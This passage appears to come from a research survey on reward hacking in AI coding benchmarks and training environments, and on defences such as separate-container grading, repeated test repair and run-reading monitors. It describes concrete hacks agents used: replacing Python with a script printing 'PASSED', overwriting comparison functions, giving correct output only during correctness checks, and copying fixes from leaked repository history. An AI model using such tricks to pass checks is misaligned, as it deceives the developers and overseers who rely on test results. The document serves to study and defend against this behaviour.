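| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attack with no help | Attack with a list of known hacks | Attack with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
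| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separate grading, one checked repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Separate grading and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Moving the grader to its own container cut the success rate of unaided attacks by more than half, without any improvement to the tests. It helped even more against known hacks, most of which replace a program that the grader relies on. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the hacks from the earlier audit as specific to each task and therefore hard to patch. But the effect of moving the grader suggests that many tasks share one weakness, which is that the grader runs in the same container where the policy has been working.

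Separation gave almost no protection against an attacker that could read the grader's code. Those attacks exploit what the tests fail to check, and only repeated repair of the tests reduced their success much. Even after that repair, 63.1% of the attacks succeeded, and at least one of three succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks. A policy in training may attempt a task many more than three times, but it isn't told to cheat and shouldn't have the grader's code.

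One task, a bug in the Astropy library, shows why a single repair often isn't enough. At first, the attacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After the fixer stopped that, the attacker replaced the function for comparing results with one that does nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, it made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the version with one repair and in none of three on the final version.

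The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, not counting some of the model reviews. This is far less than the cost of two hours of an engineer's time, but the engineers mostly made sure that correct work could pass, while the loop mostly looked for ways that incorrect work could pass. Zeng and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired tasks, so it is unknown how much the loop would reduce gaming in training.

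### Measures that don't depend on the tests

Separate grading is one of several protections that work the same way whether an expert or a model wrote the tests:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Storing answers for test inputs the policy can see | Wrong code that the tests miss, and any copy of the tests left in the environment |
| Read-only or restored test files | Changing the expected results | Special-casing and changes to other software the grader uses |
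| Grading in a separate process or container | Replaced programs and altered libraries outside the submission | Submitted code that interferes with the tests while they run |
| Removing later repository history | Copying the fix from the project | Copies elsewhere, on the internet or in the model's memory |
| Blocking the network | Downloading the fix | Memorized fixes and forged dependencies |
| A judge that reads the whole run | Recognizable attempts to look up the answer | New tricks and honest mistakes |

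SWE-Bench Pro V2 restores the test files before grading, but Dan and colleagues found that this didn't prevent cheating while the tests ran in the agent's workspace. An agent that left the source code alone and replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED" got full marks. The maintainers now grade in a fresh container and copy in only the changes the agent made to the project. Some agents that couldn't download a library they needed forged one outside the project, and their submissions passed in the agent's workspace but failed in the fresh container. A forged library inside the submission would still get through, so the maintainers look for those separately.

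A fresh container also can't stop the submitted code from misbehaving once the tests start, as the Astropy attacks show. Running that code in one process and checking its results in another helps, but the code can still behave differently at different stages of grading. On a KernelBench task with the timing measured from outside, the attacker's code returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. After the fixer made the grader check the timed results too, the attacker's code computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then had to supply new inputs for every timed run.

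Leaked history can affect training as well as evaluation. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run in which the score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The policy had learned to find the reference solution in the repository's history. Poolside removed the history, but a review of samples then revealed further problems.

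An agent may still find the answer after a repair removes one copy of it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe repairing a SWE-Bench Pro task. An early version of the repair sealed the repository's history. It seemed to work, because replaying an earlier attempt to read the protected version failed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. The researchers therefore recommend letting agents try the repaired task again as well as replaying the old exploit.

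Closing a shortcut can also show how much a score depended on it. In another of Luo and colleagues' cases, three models had reconstructed a robot's design by downloading a description of it. With the network blocked, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. By contrast, one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and still solved 237 of them after the maintainers blocked the site. A model that copies an answer may therefore be able to find it honestly. Still, Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's scores dropped sharply without access to the history and the open internet.

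These barriers are still needed when a model is told not to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and found that explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models tested but didn't eliminate it.

### Judges that read the task and the run

*The Verification Horizon* describes two judges that the Qwen Team added to its training because some shortcuts are hard to block in advance. Before training begins, one judge explores each task's project and runs commands to decide whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Compared with human labels, its best version had an F1 score of 81.2 for judging whether the tests match the instruction, and between 90 and 95 for judging clarity. Filtering out tasks that this judge rejected improved the policy's scores on two of three benchmarks and made little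 difference on the third.

The other judge monitors the policy during training. It reads the whole run, including commands, network requests and opened files, because the final patch can look the same whether the policy copied the fix or worked it out. If the run matches a known pattern of cheating, such as searching for the original pull request, the policy loses reward for those steps. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs and adds any new patterns to the list of known ones.

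The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer looking only at test results would have concluded that monitoring made the policy worse. The rise in clean passes suggests that the policy had not been learning skills it could have learned. However, the same monitor was used both in training and to count the hacks, so if the policy had learned a trick that the monitor didn't recognize, those passes would count as clean.

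Such judges are more accurate when they can read the policy's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues asked a judge to tell hacked runs from honest ones. It ranked a hacked run as more suspicious than an honest one 97% of the time with the reasoning and 92% of the time without it. Both rates are good, but a judge that reads thousands of runs will still make many mistakes. A monitor that looks for cheating also won't catch an honest patch that is wrong, because that takes a better test or a careful reading of the code.

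### Decisions that need a person

Running code can show that two patches behave differently, but it can't always show which one solves the task as intended. Among the SWE-smith runs that Rajan examined, 15 patches differed from the gold patch because they followed the issue more closely. A loop that treats the gold patch as correct would write tests that reject them. Someone who understands the project has to decide whether to change the issue or the gold patch.

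Tightening a test can require the same kind of judgement. Rajan found a scientific task whose grader accepted a susceptibility map after all its values were multiplied by 1.34. Rajan's pipeline repaired the graders of four similar tasks but did not change this one, because the right limit depends on how far a sound method may underestimate the true values. In the statistical task where the fixer rejected reasonable solutions, a person would have to decide whether the task allows solvers to change the model's objective.

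People also catch false alarms. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. OpenAI's earlier audit suggested that people may also notice weak tests that agents miss. Engineers seem most useful after a model has narrowed the search, when they can concentrate on what the task should require.

Experts are well suited to approving changes to tests, since a repair can change the task without anyone noticing. Dan and colleagues prohibited changing a hidden test to match an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. Zeng and colleagues had a model approve changes, and removing that review made only a small difference to attacks and honest solutions. They didn't test human approval, and a pass rate wouldn't necessarily show that the task had changed.

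For some tasks, no change to the tests will help. One Terminal-Bench task asks the policy to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container, the result looks the same as if the policy had only deleted the file. The maintainers can give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the task.
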